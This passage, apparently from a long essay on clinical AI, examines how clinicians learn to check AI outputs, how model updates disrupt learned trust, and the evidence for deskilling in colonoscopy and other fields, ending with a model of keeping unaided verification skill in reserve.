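The individual results are less solid than the pattern. Bernhofer and colleagues had only about 50 trainee colonoscopies with CADe, and their experts treated more patients who had come to have a known polyp removed. The senior spine surgeon read 50 X-rays, so his gain of two percentage points is one X-ray. Inkpen and colleagues had only nine high performers and grouped volunteers by their scores in one stage of the experiment. The nine scored 88% in that stage and 83% in an earlier one, both without the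 AI, so the 88% may have been partly luck, which would hide a gain of a few points with the AI. Such a gain would fit better with the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which teams tended to gain when people alone outperformed the AI.

Even so, an expert may check the AI faster than anyone else in the clinic and still have the worst net gain, because experts tend to improve less with its help. At the invented clinic's threshold rate of 0.005 errors per minute, the 4.3 percentage point improvement that Singapore's senior residents achieved would justify up to 8.6 extra minutes per case. The consultants' 1.6 points would justify up to 3.2 minutes, if the gain is real. For a high performer who gains nothing, any extra time is a loss.

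The people who gain most from the AI are also poor at catching its mistakes. When the AI in the blood-vessel experiment was wrong, low performers rejected its answer 36% of the time and high performers 80% of the time. Skill in the task is enough to explain the high performers' result, so they may have needed no special insight into the AI. Someone who ignored the AI and judged about 88% of the clips correctly would reject about 88% of its wrong answers, unless those clips were unusually hard. There is little sign that practice with the AI improved the volunteers' performance. They were right 75% of the time in their first stage with the AI, when they received feedback, and 73% in the next, when they did not.

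Inkpen and colleagues also found that the kind of mistake the AI makes matters. They tested three versions with the same overall accuracy. The volunteers were better at recognising flowing vessels than stalled ones, so they could more easily reject a false report of a stall. With a version that made mostly this kind of mistake, the middle group improved from 70% to 80%. With the other two versions, the improvement was small and could have been due to chance. A clinic could make checking easier without training anyone by choosing a system whose errors its staff already know how to spot.

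For many experts, the benefit of AI may be speed. The most experienced readers of the aneurysm scans took 118 seconds per scan with AI and 154 without it, and the senior spine surgeon saved about 10 seconds per X-ray. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, the median reading time fell from 6 seconds to 3 with no significant change in diagnostic accuracy. The time saved in that study did not follow experience, as a reader with 17 years' experience went from 9 seconds to 3, while one with 14 years' experience saved almost nothing.

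### Three reasons why checking gets faster

A clinic's staff may start checking AI drafts faster for reasons other than improved skill. Suppose a person in the search model spends 12.3 minutes checking each draft in January and 7.9 minutes in December. She may have learned to find errors in half the time. She may have learned that the AI now makes errors less often, in which case she is right to check less. Or she may be checking less even though the AI makes errors as often as before.

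| | AI's error rate | Average time to find an error | Planted errors she catches | Drafts with an escaped error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, 12.3 minutes | 10% | 5 min | 92% | 0.85% |
| December, better checking | 10% | 2.5 min | 96% | 0.42% |
| December, justified trust | 4.1% | 5 min | 79% | 0.85% |
| December, less checking | 10% | 5 min | 79% | 2.1% |

Her checking time is 7.9 minutes in all three December rows, so the clinic can't tell from timing her which row applies. It can test whether she has become better at finding errors by planting 50 of them, since she would catch about 48 if she had and about 40 otherwise. To distinguish justified trust from less checking, the clinic also has to know how often the AI is wrong, which requires a sample of the AI's unaltered drafts with independently established answers.

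The clinic could instead wait for errors to occur naturally, but at an error rate of 4% it would need about 1,250 drafts to collect 50 of them, and someone would have to find every error she missed. Her confidence is a poor substitute for measuring how many errors she catches. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people became worse at detecting AI errors as they relied on AI more, but their confidence did not fall.

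None of the reading-time studies above separates the three explanations in this way. Researchers could show an endoscopist like Karthikeyan's surgeon recorded examinations in which the software failed to mark a known polyp. If they did this soon after the hospital introduced CADe and again a year later, they would learn whether he missed more of these polyps as his examinations got shorter.

### The cost of learning

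Training can take a long time and achieve only a modest improvement. In *Improving the diagnostic performance of inexperienced readers for thyroid nodules*, 26 inexperienced readers studied 3,000 cases on their own, which would take 25 hours at half a minute per case. Their accuracy rose from 68.0% to 71.2%, and AI assistance then raised it to 75.8%. The improvement from studying was clear only among the radiology residents. The readers got the AI only after they had studied, and it might have helped them less before, so these results don't show that AI can replace such training.

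Much of the learning happens without formal training. Tsim and colleagues cite a survey of graduate medical trainees in which 97.1% had received no formal instruction in AI, but 85.5% already used AI tools for clinical decisions, writing or research. A hospital that offers no course saves staff time, but its trainees must learn the AI's weaknesses from their own cases, and their mistakes may harm some patients.

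A ten-hour formal course adds 0.2 minutes per case when spread over 3,000 cases, but 3 minutes per case over 200. Suppose a clinician takes 5 minutes to check each of her first 50 cases, and this time falls by 15% each time the number of cases she has handled doubles. She takes 4.25 minutes by the 100th case and 3.6 by the 200th, and drops below the invented clinic's 4-minute break-even point at about the 130th.

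If she spreads the course time over 3,000 cases, she needs to get her checking time down to 3.8 minutes, which she reaches after about 160 cases. With only 200 cases, she would have to check each one in less than a minute, which would take nearly 50,000 cases to achieve on the same learning curve. A specialist who sees the relevant condition once or twice a week may therefore never recover the time she spent on the course, however well she learns. The clinic could send those cases to one colleague, who would see enough of them to make the training worthwhile. Refresher courses and practice without the AI to preserve skill both add to the time a specialist has to recover.

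### Updates that break what users have learned

An update that makes an AI more accurate can make the team perform worse. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who uses an AI to predict which patients will soon return to hospital. The AI is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it with elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is right 98% of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients.

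Suppose the old version of the AI erred on 5 of every 100 patients, and the doctor knew its weaknesses well enough to correct all 5 errors. The new version errs on 2, both elderly. If she accepts its answers for elderly patients, as she did with the old version, she misses both errors, and the number left uncorrected rises from 0 to 2.

Bansal and colleagues tested how updating an AI affects the people who work with it, using paid workers in an online game. An AI labelled 150 objects as defective or not, and the workers either accepted each label or had the right answer computed. They gained 4 cents for accepting a correct label, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one and gained nothing for having the answer computed. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its errors followed a simple rule that the workers could learn, such as failing on blue squares. After 75 objects, an update raised its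 accuracy to 85%. Workers did better than they would have without an update when the new version made only errors that the old one had also made. When it made new kinds of error, they did worse than with the old, less accurate AI, because they had to learn its weaknesses again.

The payments made this outcome likely. A worker who knew exactly where both versions failed would have earned only 15 cents more from the better AI over the last 75 objects, so accepting a single new error was enough to cancel the benefit. The game lasted only 150 objects, and a longer one would have given workers more time to recover. It therefore shows that an update can hurt a team, but not how long the harm would last in a hospital.

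To measure how far an update preserves what users have learned, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases both versions get right / cases the old version gets right

They calculated it for programs that predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, training each program first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The scores ranged from 40% to 76%. A score of 40% means that the new version was wrong on 60% of the cases the old one had got right, even though it was the better predictor overall. Real updates seldom involve 25 times as much data, so these scores may be unusually low.

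A high score is not enough to protect the user either. The hospital doctor's update would score 93/95, or 98%, because it gets wrong only 2 of the 95 cases that the old version got right. The update still causes harm because those 2 are among the patients for whom she has stopped checking. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define an update as compatible for a particular user if it introduces no new errors in the cases where that user trusts the AI.

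Developers can make updates more compatible by penalizing the new version during training for errors the old version did not make. Bansal and colleagues found that a small penalty improved compatibility with little loss of accuracy, while a large one made the new version noticeably less accurate. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) fitted the penalty to individual users, which improved this trade-off by about 20% on average and by much more for some users.

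Language models have the same problem. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined six updates on six benchmarks. Average accuracy could rise even when the new version failed on questions that the old one had answered correctly. No single signal, such as the new version's confidence, reliably predicted which questions these would be. Vendors therefore have no simple way to flag the outputs that have become worse.

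Users may not notice an update. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2025) asked 252 people to identify soldiers in American Civil War photographs with the help of facial recognition. The program switched between a 2017 model and a 2021 model without notice. When asked whether the model had changed since the previous photograph, participants were right 49% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. *Update Opacity* (2026) points out that an unannounced change can undermine the experience on which people had based reasonable trust in the system.

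In this case the newer model helped. People found 63% of the correct matches with it and 56% with the older one, and they spent about 17 seconds less on each search, perhaps because it gave them fewer candidates to look through. But they used the two models for only eight searches, so they had no time to form habits that a change could disrupt, unlike the doctor in the hospital example, who had used her AI for a year.

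A clinician keeps her medical skill after an update, so she should relearn the system faster than she first learned it. In the worst case, each update returns her checking time to 5 minutes and she repeats the whole learning curve. Her average time then stays below 4 minutes only if updates are at least 310 cases apart, or 390 if each requires an hour of retraining. A clinician with 3,000 cases a year handles 310 in less than six weeks. One with 200 cases a year needs about a year and a half, and by then the vendor may well have updated the system again.

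A clinic can shorten the relearning by keeping a set of old cases with known answers and running every new version on them before staff use it. The cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong show clinicians where to look for new errors. With 300 old cases, the clinic has a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a new kind of error that affects 1% of its patients.

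## Loss of unaided skill

A clinician may get worse at working without an AI system while she is getting to know it. The usual explanation is that the AI does the routine part of a task, so she practices that part less and her unaided performance declines, as it would with any rarely used skill. She needs the same skill to judge the AI's output, so she then checks more slowly, misses more errors, or both.

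Lijo's search model gives a rough estimate of that last step. Suppose a doctor used to need 5 minutes on average to find an error in a draft and now needs 7.5. If 10% of drafts contain an error, then with Lijo's costs her best checking time rises from 12.3 minutes to 15.5, and the share of drafts in which she misses an error rises from 0.85% to 1.3%. If she doesn't notice the decline and keeps checking for 12.3 minutes, she misses an error in 1.9% of drafts.

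How well this explanation fits depends on what the AI takes over. A doctor who lets an AI draft all her notes stops writing them. An endoscopist who uses CADe still steers the endoscope and looks at the same bowel wall, so she keeps most of her practice, though she may search differently.

Unaided performance can also fall while the skill stays intact. An endoscopist may put in less effort, for example by withdrawing the endoscope faster. Or she may have got used to waiting for the AI's marks, and so look less thoroughly without them than she could. A hospital needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. Relearning a lost skill takes training, but more time per patient might restore effort, and a short spell without the AI might break the habit of waiting.

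### Two studies of colonoscopy

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced CADe at the end of 2021. The centres were taking part in a randomised trial, so the software came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before CADe arrived and the three months after, leaving out the first 100 procedures at each centre while staff got used to it. The 19 endoscopists, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years' experience, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

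Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics from November 2021 to June 2025. Each worked first without computer-aided detection (CADe), then with it, then without it again, and aimed for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000. The less experienced group found more polyps with CADe. After it was removed, neither group's polyp detection differed significantly from its starting level.

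| | Poland | Norway, experienced | Norway, less experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopists | 19 | 6 | 7 |
| What counts as detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Detection before CADe | 28.4% | 28.3% | 31.9% |
| Detection with CADe | 25.3% | 26.7% | 39.5% |
| Detection without CADe, after exposure | 22.4% | 27.2% | 36.3% |
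| Odds ratio, unaided after against before | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |

An odds ratio of 1 means no change, and a value below 1 means endoscopists became less likely to find something. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

### Objections to the Polish result

Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy: Could It Be Making Us Worse?*, worries mainly that the patients in the two periods differed. Those in the later period were slightly younger, and more of them were men. These differences can't explain much of the fall. Endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points to lower detection by six points. The median age only fell from 62 to 59. Adenomas are more common in men, so the larger share of men should have raised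 detection a little. The fall also remained when Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex.

Unrecorded differences between the two periods are harder to rule out. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the later period, and the four centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The patients from the waiting lists may have had fewer adenomas. More than a third of the patients in the main comparison have no recorded reason for their examination.

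The extra patients may also have changed the pace of work. An endoscopist who hurries will find fewer adenomas, whatever her skill, and the most obvious sign of hurrying would be a shorter withdrawal of the endoscope. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal times, which Zhou considers an important gap. Those times would probably have been the most useful of the missing data for distinguishing lost skill from lower effort.

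*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that reviews how AI affects human skill, reports another objection to the study. Neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the number of advanced adenomas (those closest to becoming cancer) fell significantly, which the critics find hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection seems weaker than it sounds. Adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop of about a fifth, as did the share of patients with an adenoma. The number per colonoscopy varies more from patient to patient, so the same drop is harder to distinguish from chance. Advanced adenomas stayed at 0.06 per colonoscopy, but they are so rare that the confidence interval allows a rise or a fall of about half. The study therefore gives no evidence that endoscopists missed more advanced adenomas, but it could easily have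 failed to detect such a change.

The fall was also uneven. Detection fell at all four centres, but at the one with the highest starting rate it fell from 39.7% to 27.6%. Budzyń and colleagues accept that part of this change could have occurred because an unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three months, with or without AI. At the other three centres combined, detection fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, which could be due to chance. The rate for the five women among the endoscopists fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. With so few endoscopists, a change in how a handful of them worked could produce most of the result.

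The fall may still be real. Sánchez treats it as a signal, his label for findings from a single study or from a design open to confounding. Of the nine studies behind his review's main conclusions, this study is the only one about whether clinicians keep a skill.

### Limits of the Norwegian trial

The Norwegian result does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced endoscopists, the confidence interval extends down to an odds ratio of 0.76, which would mean a fall of roughly five points, from 28.3% to about 23%. An odds ratio of about 0.8 lies inside both this interval and the Polish one, so the two studies do not flatly contradict each other, though the comparison is loose because they count different things. To have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point fall from a similar starting rate, researchers would need about 3,400 unaided colonoscopies before CADe and as many after it.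 The six experienced endoscopists did just over 1,000 in each phase.

Pedersen and colleagues counted polyps of at least 5 mm because Norway's quality registry records them without waiting for a pathologist. Endoscopists judge the size by eye and often disagree. The measure would also miss a decline that affected only smaller polyps, where a lapse in searching might first appear, though these are the least likely to matter to the patient. Unlike the Polish detection rate, the Norwegian count includes sessile serrated lesions, flat growths that can also become cancer.

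Every endoscopist went through the phases in the same order, so the trial can't separate the effect of CADe from anything else that changed over the years. This matters most for the less experienced group, whose last-phase procedures took place on average 17 months after their first-phase ones. If they were improving anyway, that could have hidden a loss. The share of their patients with inflammatory bowel disease, in whom endoscopists found far fewer polyps, also fell from 26% to 15%. Three of the seven endoscopists did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Detection in the group seems to rise from 31.9% to 36.3%, but nearly all of the rise disappears after adjusting for which endoscopist did each procedure.

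Another problem, which a larger trial would not fix, is that CADe did not help the experienced group. They found polyps in 28.3% of patients before they had it and in 26.7% while they used it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced endoscopists may have been less enthusiastic about the software, and some endoscopists found its sound signal disturbing. People who take little notice of an AI have little opportunity to become dependent on it. The trial is therefore reassuring about experts who work alongside CADe but much less informative about experts who rely on it.

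The two studies also measured unaided work at different times. The Polish endoscopists were working without CADe on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues infer that deskilling may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish figures are the better guide for a hospital where the AI is sometimes unavailable, and the Norwegian figures for a hospital that stops using it.

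A Japanese study also found no decline. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), it assessed 53 endoscopists over three years and 4,712 colonoscopies, some with CADe and some without. Endoscopists who started with a detection rate of 25% or more kept improving in their unaided procedures, and those who started lower showed no significant change. Pedersen and colleagues object that people improve for many reasons over three years, but their own trial has the same weakness. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review that compares the Polish study with a prospective trial that found no sign of deskilling, calls the evidence inconsistent. A large and lasting loss among experienced endoscopists now looks unlikely, though a drop of a few points on days without the AI is still quite possible.

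### Lost skill, less effort or waiting for the mark

Even if the Polish drop was real, lack of practice is a poor explanation for it. The endoscopists did 795 colonoscopies without AI in the first period and 648 in the second, so they were still practising unaided about four fifths as often as before. The drop was also very quick. To rule out unrelated changes in skill, Budzyń and colleagues argue that endoscopists this experienced are unlikely to change much within a few months. The same argument makes it unlikely that CADe greatly reduced their skill in that time, whereas effort or attention could change much faster.

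Romańczyk, one of the study's lead researchers, told the news service Science in Poland that the team did not know whether doctors see less without the AI or do the examination differently. In the paper, he and his colleagues suspect that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when they work without it, which would be a change in behaviour more than a loss of ability.

There is some direct evidence that CADe changes how endoscopists look for polyps. In a letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov (2025) describe an eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists using CADe moved their eyes over a shorter distance and more often mistook normal tissue for polyps. Levartovsky and Kopylov conclude that endoscopists wait for the software's marks instead of searching systematically. But the experiment recorded eye movements while the AI was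 in use, so it doesn't show that the habit continues once the AI is off. Budzyń and colleagues also cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they merely expected support from an AI.

Attention can change within a single day. *Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection*, a conference abstract, analysed 1,700 colonoscopies at a Montreal hospital by their place in the endoscopist's schedule. With CADe, endoscopists found adenomas in 49.9% of patients in their first three procedures and in 39.9% after that. Without CADe, the rates were 39.4% and 40.9%. Endoscopists don't lose skill over a few procedures, so tiredness with the alerts is a much more plausible explanation for the drop. The study did not measure what happens on days without the AI, but it shows that detection can fall by ten percentage points without a loss of skill.

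In another letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose a more favourable reading, which they call "skill reallocation". They argue that if a tool reliably does part of a task, clinicians practise that part less and attend more to other parts, such as exposing hidden folds of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They see harm only where an institution fails to preserve the abilities people need when the tool is missing or wrong. They go too far in saying that the Polish study shows this reallocation already happening. The study did not measure how well endoscopists exposed the bowel wall or what they did with the attention CADe freed, and detection with CADe was no higher than it had been before CADe was introduced.

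In their published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori say they designed the study to generate hypotheses, and they call for trials to test whether the effect is genuine. In such a trial, researchers could tell the explanations apart by recording withdrawal times and eye movements and by asking the endoscopists to find polyps in recorded examinations. Recordings show everyone the same tissue at the same pace, so an endoscopist who spots as many polyps in them as she did before, but fewer in her own patients, still has the skill to recognise polyps.

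### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. Most could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft well, even when they said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding the next navigational step and recognising instrument failures. Their performance on these tasks was related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was flying.

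Margondai and colleagues call aviation the best-established template for how AI may affect skill. If the pattern carries over to medicine, endoscopists would keep their manual skill better than their judgement. That would make it harder for them to check AI outputs, because recognising a wrong output takes much the same skill as recognising a failed instrument.

Manual skill can also fade. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori cite *Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016), in which 126 airline pilots flew an instrument approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who land only a few times a month, were less precise than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total experience did, which is consistent with skills fading through lack of use.

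Both studies probably show a loss of skill, since every airline pilot once had to qualify in these tasks. But neither tested the same pilots before and after years of automated flying, so how skilled each pilot used to be is unknown. Other differences between long-haul and short-haul pilots could also explain the gap between them.

### Learners who never acquire the skill

The best experiments on AI and skill involve people who were learning something new. They show a failure to learn, which Berzin and Topol call never-skilling, but provide no direct evidence on whether experts lose skills they already have.

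In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete short tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, the programmers who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks either. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about debugging, the skill a programmer most needs to check AI-written code.

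Programmers who asked the assistant for explanations or asked it conceptual questions tended to do better in the quiz than those who had it write the code. But the programmers chose how to use it, so the difference may simply reflect that the more curious or capable ones asked more questions.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. Some practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a tutoring version that gave hints instead of answers, and some without AI. All of them then took an exam without AI.

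| Compared with students who had no AI | Practice problems | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutoring version | 127% higher | No significant difference |

The tutoring version prevented the harm, but a large improvement during practice produced no measurable improvement on the exam. A teaching hospital could similarly overestimate its trainees' unaided skill if it judged them by how well they do with the AI switched on.

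In the Norwegian trial, less experienced endoscopists did better with CADe, but after its removal they were back at about their starting level, despite well over a year of practice. This could mean that CADe held back their learning. It might also be normal, because Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates stopped rising after about 300 colonoscopies. Only a comparison with trainees who never had CADe could settle this.

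Research on calculators is a reason not to assume that AI will erode students' skills. Margondai and colleagues cite meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They suggest that generative AI may be different because it takes over the reasoning as well as the arithmetic, but they present this as a hypothesis with limited support. The Turkish experiment suggests that the effect on skill depends at least partly on whether the tool leaves the student something to work out.

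Surveys add little to this evidence because they don't measure what people can do. A hospital that asks its doctors whether they are losing their skills, for example, will learn only how worried they are. In one survey that Margondai and colleagues describe, 319 knowledge workers reported 936 occasions on which they had used generative AI, and they reported less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI. Such self-reports can be wrong. The Turkish students who did worse in the exam after using the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and METR's developers believed that AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

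### How lost skill inflates the gain

Suppose a clinic measures errors per 100 cases when it adopts an AI and again after a few years of routine use. The gross gain can grow between the two measurements just because the clinician gets worse at working unaided, as long as she still makes fewer errors alone than the AI does.

| Errors per 100 cases (invented figures) | At adoption | After skill loss |
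|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 8 | 9.5 |
| AI alone | 10 | 10 |
| Clinician with AI | 7 | 7.5 |
| Gain against current unaided performance | 1 | 2 |
| Gain against unaided performance at adoption | 1 | 0.5 |

The measured gain has doubled, but the team now makes more errors than before. The clinician also does worse whenever the AI is unavailable.

Skill loss can even change the sign of the net gain. If checking takes 3 minutes per case and the clinic's threshold rate is 0.005 errors per minute, checking has to prevent 1.5 errors per 100 cases to be worthwhile. At adoption, the net gain is −0.5 errors per 100 cases, which gives the clinic reason to give up the AI or check less. After the skill loss, the net gain seems to be +0.5, and the collaboration passes the test of efficiency because the clinician's unaided performance has worsened. The net gain is −1 when measured against her original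 performance.

In this formula, the inflation stops once the clinician makes more errors than the AI, because the AI then becomes the standard of comparison and its error rate doesn't depend on her skill. But if a hospital compares the team only with unaided clinicians, for example because the law does not let an AI decide alone, every further loss of skill makes the AI look more valuable.

Something like this may have happened in Poland. After CADe was introduced, endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with it and 22.4% without it, so CADe seems to have added three points. But detection with CADe was still three points lower than the 28.4% recorded before it was introduced. Whether CADe appears to help therefore depends on the baseline, though either difference could be due to chance, and the patients may have changed.

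Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this could have exaggerated the benefit of CADe in randomised trials, where endoscopists who also use AI perform the control colonoscopies without it. A meta-analysis of 44 trials that Zhou cites found detection rates of 44.7% with CADe and 36.7% without. If endoscopists in all of these trials had lost six points on their unaided procedures, the true gain would be two points instead of eight. Zhou replies that supporting this claim would require checking each trial to see whether the endoscopists had used CADe before. Even those who were new to it might be affected if they alternated between colonoscopies with and without CADe during the trial. The suggestion also depends on the Polish drop being real and typical, and the Norwegian and Japanese results are evidence against that.

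A clinic can avoid overstating the gain from the AI by measuring unaided performance before adopting it and keeping that figure as a fixed baseline. In the example, the gain is then 0.5 errors instead of 2. The difference of 1.5 is how many more errors the clinician now makes without the AI, so a clinic that publishes both gains also shows how much skill its staff have lost.

Before adopting AI, a clinic can store a set of past cases with known answers and have clinicians judge them without AI, then repeat the test every year or two with unseen cases of the same difficulty. This is safer than relying on the old error rate, because the clinic's patients will change, as they did in Poland. The method works well for scans and photographs. It is harder to use for colonoscopy, because a recording can test whether an endoscopist recognises a polyp but not whether she would have pointed the endoscope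 at it.

The fixed baseline also becomes outdated. Clinicians might have improved over the same years without any AI, thanks to better instruments or training. If their old performance is still the baseline, that improvement would be wrongly attributed to the AI. The clinic can correct for this only if some comparable clinicians keep working without the AI, and they become harder to find as more hospitals adopt it.

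## The cost of keeping skill in reserve

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation removes the work that keeps operators skilled, yet still relies on them when something abnormal happens. As the automation improves, the people who have to step in get less practice. A clinic that wants staff who can work without an AI therefore has to pay for practice it does not need on a normal day. This practice maintains a skill reserve, meaning the unaided skill the clinic still has when the AI fails or the vendor withdraws it. The spending is part of the interaction cost, but a clinic that counts only the minutes staff spend checking AI outputs will leave it out.

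### Why a better checker leaves less skill behind

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation whose staff look for errors with the help of an automated checker. Its example is a software team that reviews changes to an important service. In its numerical illustration, the checker works 80% of the time, and staff have to find errors without it the other 20%.

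The model adds up the evidence from different sources. It measures evidence by the square of d′, a standard index of how well someone can tell faulty work from sound work:

d′² = 0.25 + skill + checker

Here 0.25 is the evidence available to someone with no special training, and the checker contributes nothing when it is not working. The share of errors that the staff detect is Φ(d′ − 1.645), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 1.645 is the threshold that keeps false alarms at 5%. The table shows the effect of one more unit of skill, calculated from these formulas.

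| Checker | Errors detected with skill of 2 | Errors detected with skill of 3 | Gain from the extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of order | 44.2% | 56.3% | 12.0 points |
| Working, least informative | 68.3% | 75.8% | 7.5 points |
| Working, most informative | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.1 points |

Skill also fades. In the illustration, staff lose 15% of it each period, and practice and training rebuild it:

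skill next period = 0.85 × skill now + what practice and training add

Practice means doing some of the routine work by hand, which gives up the speed of automation. A little training is cheap, but each further amount costs more. Each period, the organisation chooses the amounts of practice and training that minimise its spending plus the harm from missed errors. With a better checker, an extra unit of skill prevents fewer errors on normal days, so the organisation maintains less skill. This result does not depend on complacency or on passing losses to others, because the organisation knows that skill fades and bears all of the harm.

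| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Skill | Detection while the checker works | Detection when it first fails | Detection ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Most informative | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a simulation with invented parameters, and nobody has observed them in a real organisation. They also describe the worst case, in which the checker fails after working without trouble for a long time. People with no special training would detect 12.6% of errors, so the organisation with the best checker has very little skill left in reserve. It starts rebuilding that skill at once, and after ten periods it is only six points behind the organisation with the weakest checker.

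The organisation with the best checker still does better overall. Over a long simulated history it misses 8.8% of errors, against 15.0% with the weakest checker, even though it misses more during failures (41.3% against 23.0%). Whether it keeps too little skill depends on what it wants from the reserve. A hospital might require its staff to detect at least half of all errors at any moment, including the first day of a failure. In the illustration, this requirement adds no cost with the two weaker checkers. With the best one, it raises costs from 0.701 to 0.807 per period, in the model's units, still well below the 1.203 with the intermediate checker. An organisation with this requirement should therefore buy the best checker and spend part of the saving on skill.

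An organisation could also accept more false alarms while the checker is out of order. If the false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 20%, the organisation with the least skill detects 50.6% of errors at the start of a failure instead of 21.5%. In a clinic, however, many of those false alarms would mean calling healthy patients back for tests.

The result depends on people adding independent evidence even while the checker works. Some tools instead make expert interpretation more valuable, and improving such a tool would give an organisation more reason to maintain skill. The result can also reverse when the false-alarm rate is below about 2.3% and the team detects fewer than half of the errors. Rates that low are realistic, since false positives were even rarer in the MASAI trial of breast screening. But Gan and Gan prove that the result holds at any false-alarm rate if the checker and an untrained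 person together detect at least half of the errors. A good screening AI probably meets that condition.

The decision depends on how long failures last as well as how often they occur. Suppose failures of the intermediate checker take up 20% of the time. If they strike at random each period, the first unit of skill is worth 2.46 to the organisation, whether or not the checker is working. If failures instead last about eight periods on average, that unit is worth 1.98 while the checker works and 4.38 once it has failed. The organisation then has good reason to delay some of its training until the checker fails, provided the training takes effect quickly.

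### When retraining comes too late

Suppose a team needs a skill of 1 to meet its target and loses 10% of its skill each period. If the checker fails in period 0, the team starts training immediately, but the training has no effect until period 4. Until then, the team has to rely on its existing skill. A team with a skill of exactly 1 in period 0 has 0.90 in period 1, 0.81 in period 2 and 0.729 in period 3, so it misses its target in those three periods.

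To meet the target throughout, its starting skill K has to survive three rounds of loss:

K × 0.9³ ≥ 1, so K ≥ 1 / 0.729 = 1.372

If a share q of skill survives each period and training takes L periods to help, the team needs to start with 1 / q^(L − 1) times the required skill. The exponent is L − 1 because the team makes its first decisions before it has lost any skill. The starting skill it needs grows quickly with the delay, reaching 2.09 when training takes eight periods to help.

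A hospital needs less skill in reserve if the failure ends sooner, if working by hand keeps its staff's skills up, or if newly trained colleagues are already due to arrive. It may also be able to postpone non-urgent cases or borrow specialists from elsewhere. But retraining staff after a failure doesn't help the patients they see before the training works.

The loss rate and the delay in this example are invented, so a hospital would have to measure its own. It could estimate the loss rate by repeatedly testing unaided skill, but the tests would need to be large. For the organisation with the intermediate checker, a test with 100 faulty cases and 100 sound ones gives a standard error of about 0.8 for d′². That is easily precise enough to show that the organisation's unaided d′² of 2.71 is below the 8.56 it would need to detect 90% of errors, but too imprecise to detect the 0.37 it would lose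 in one period without practice.

### Who decides how much skill to keep

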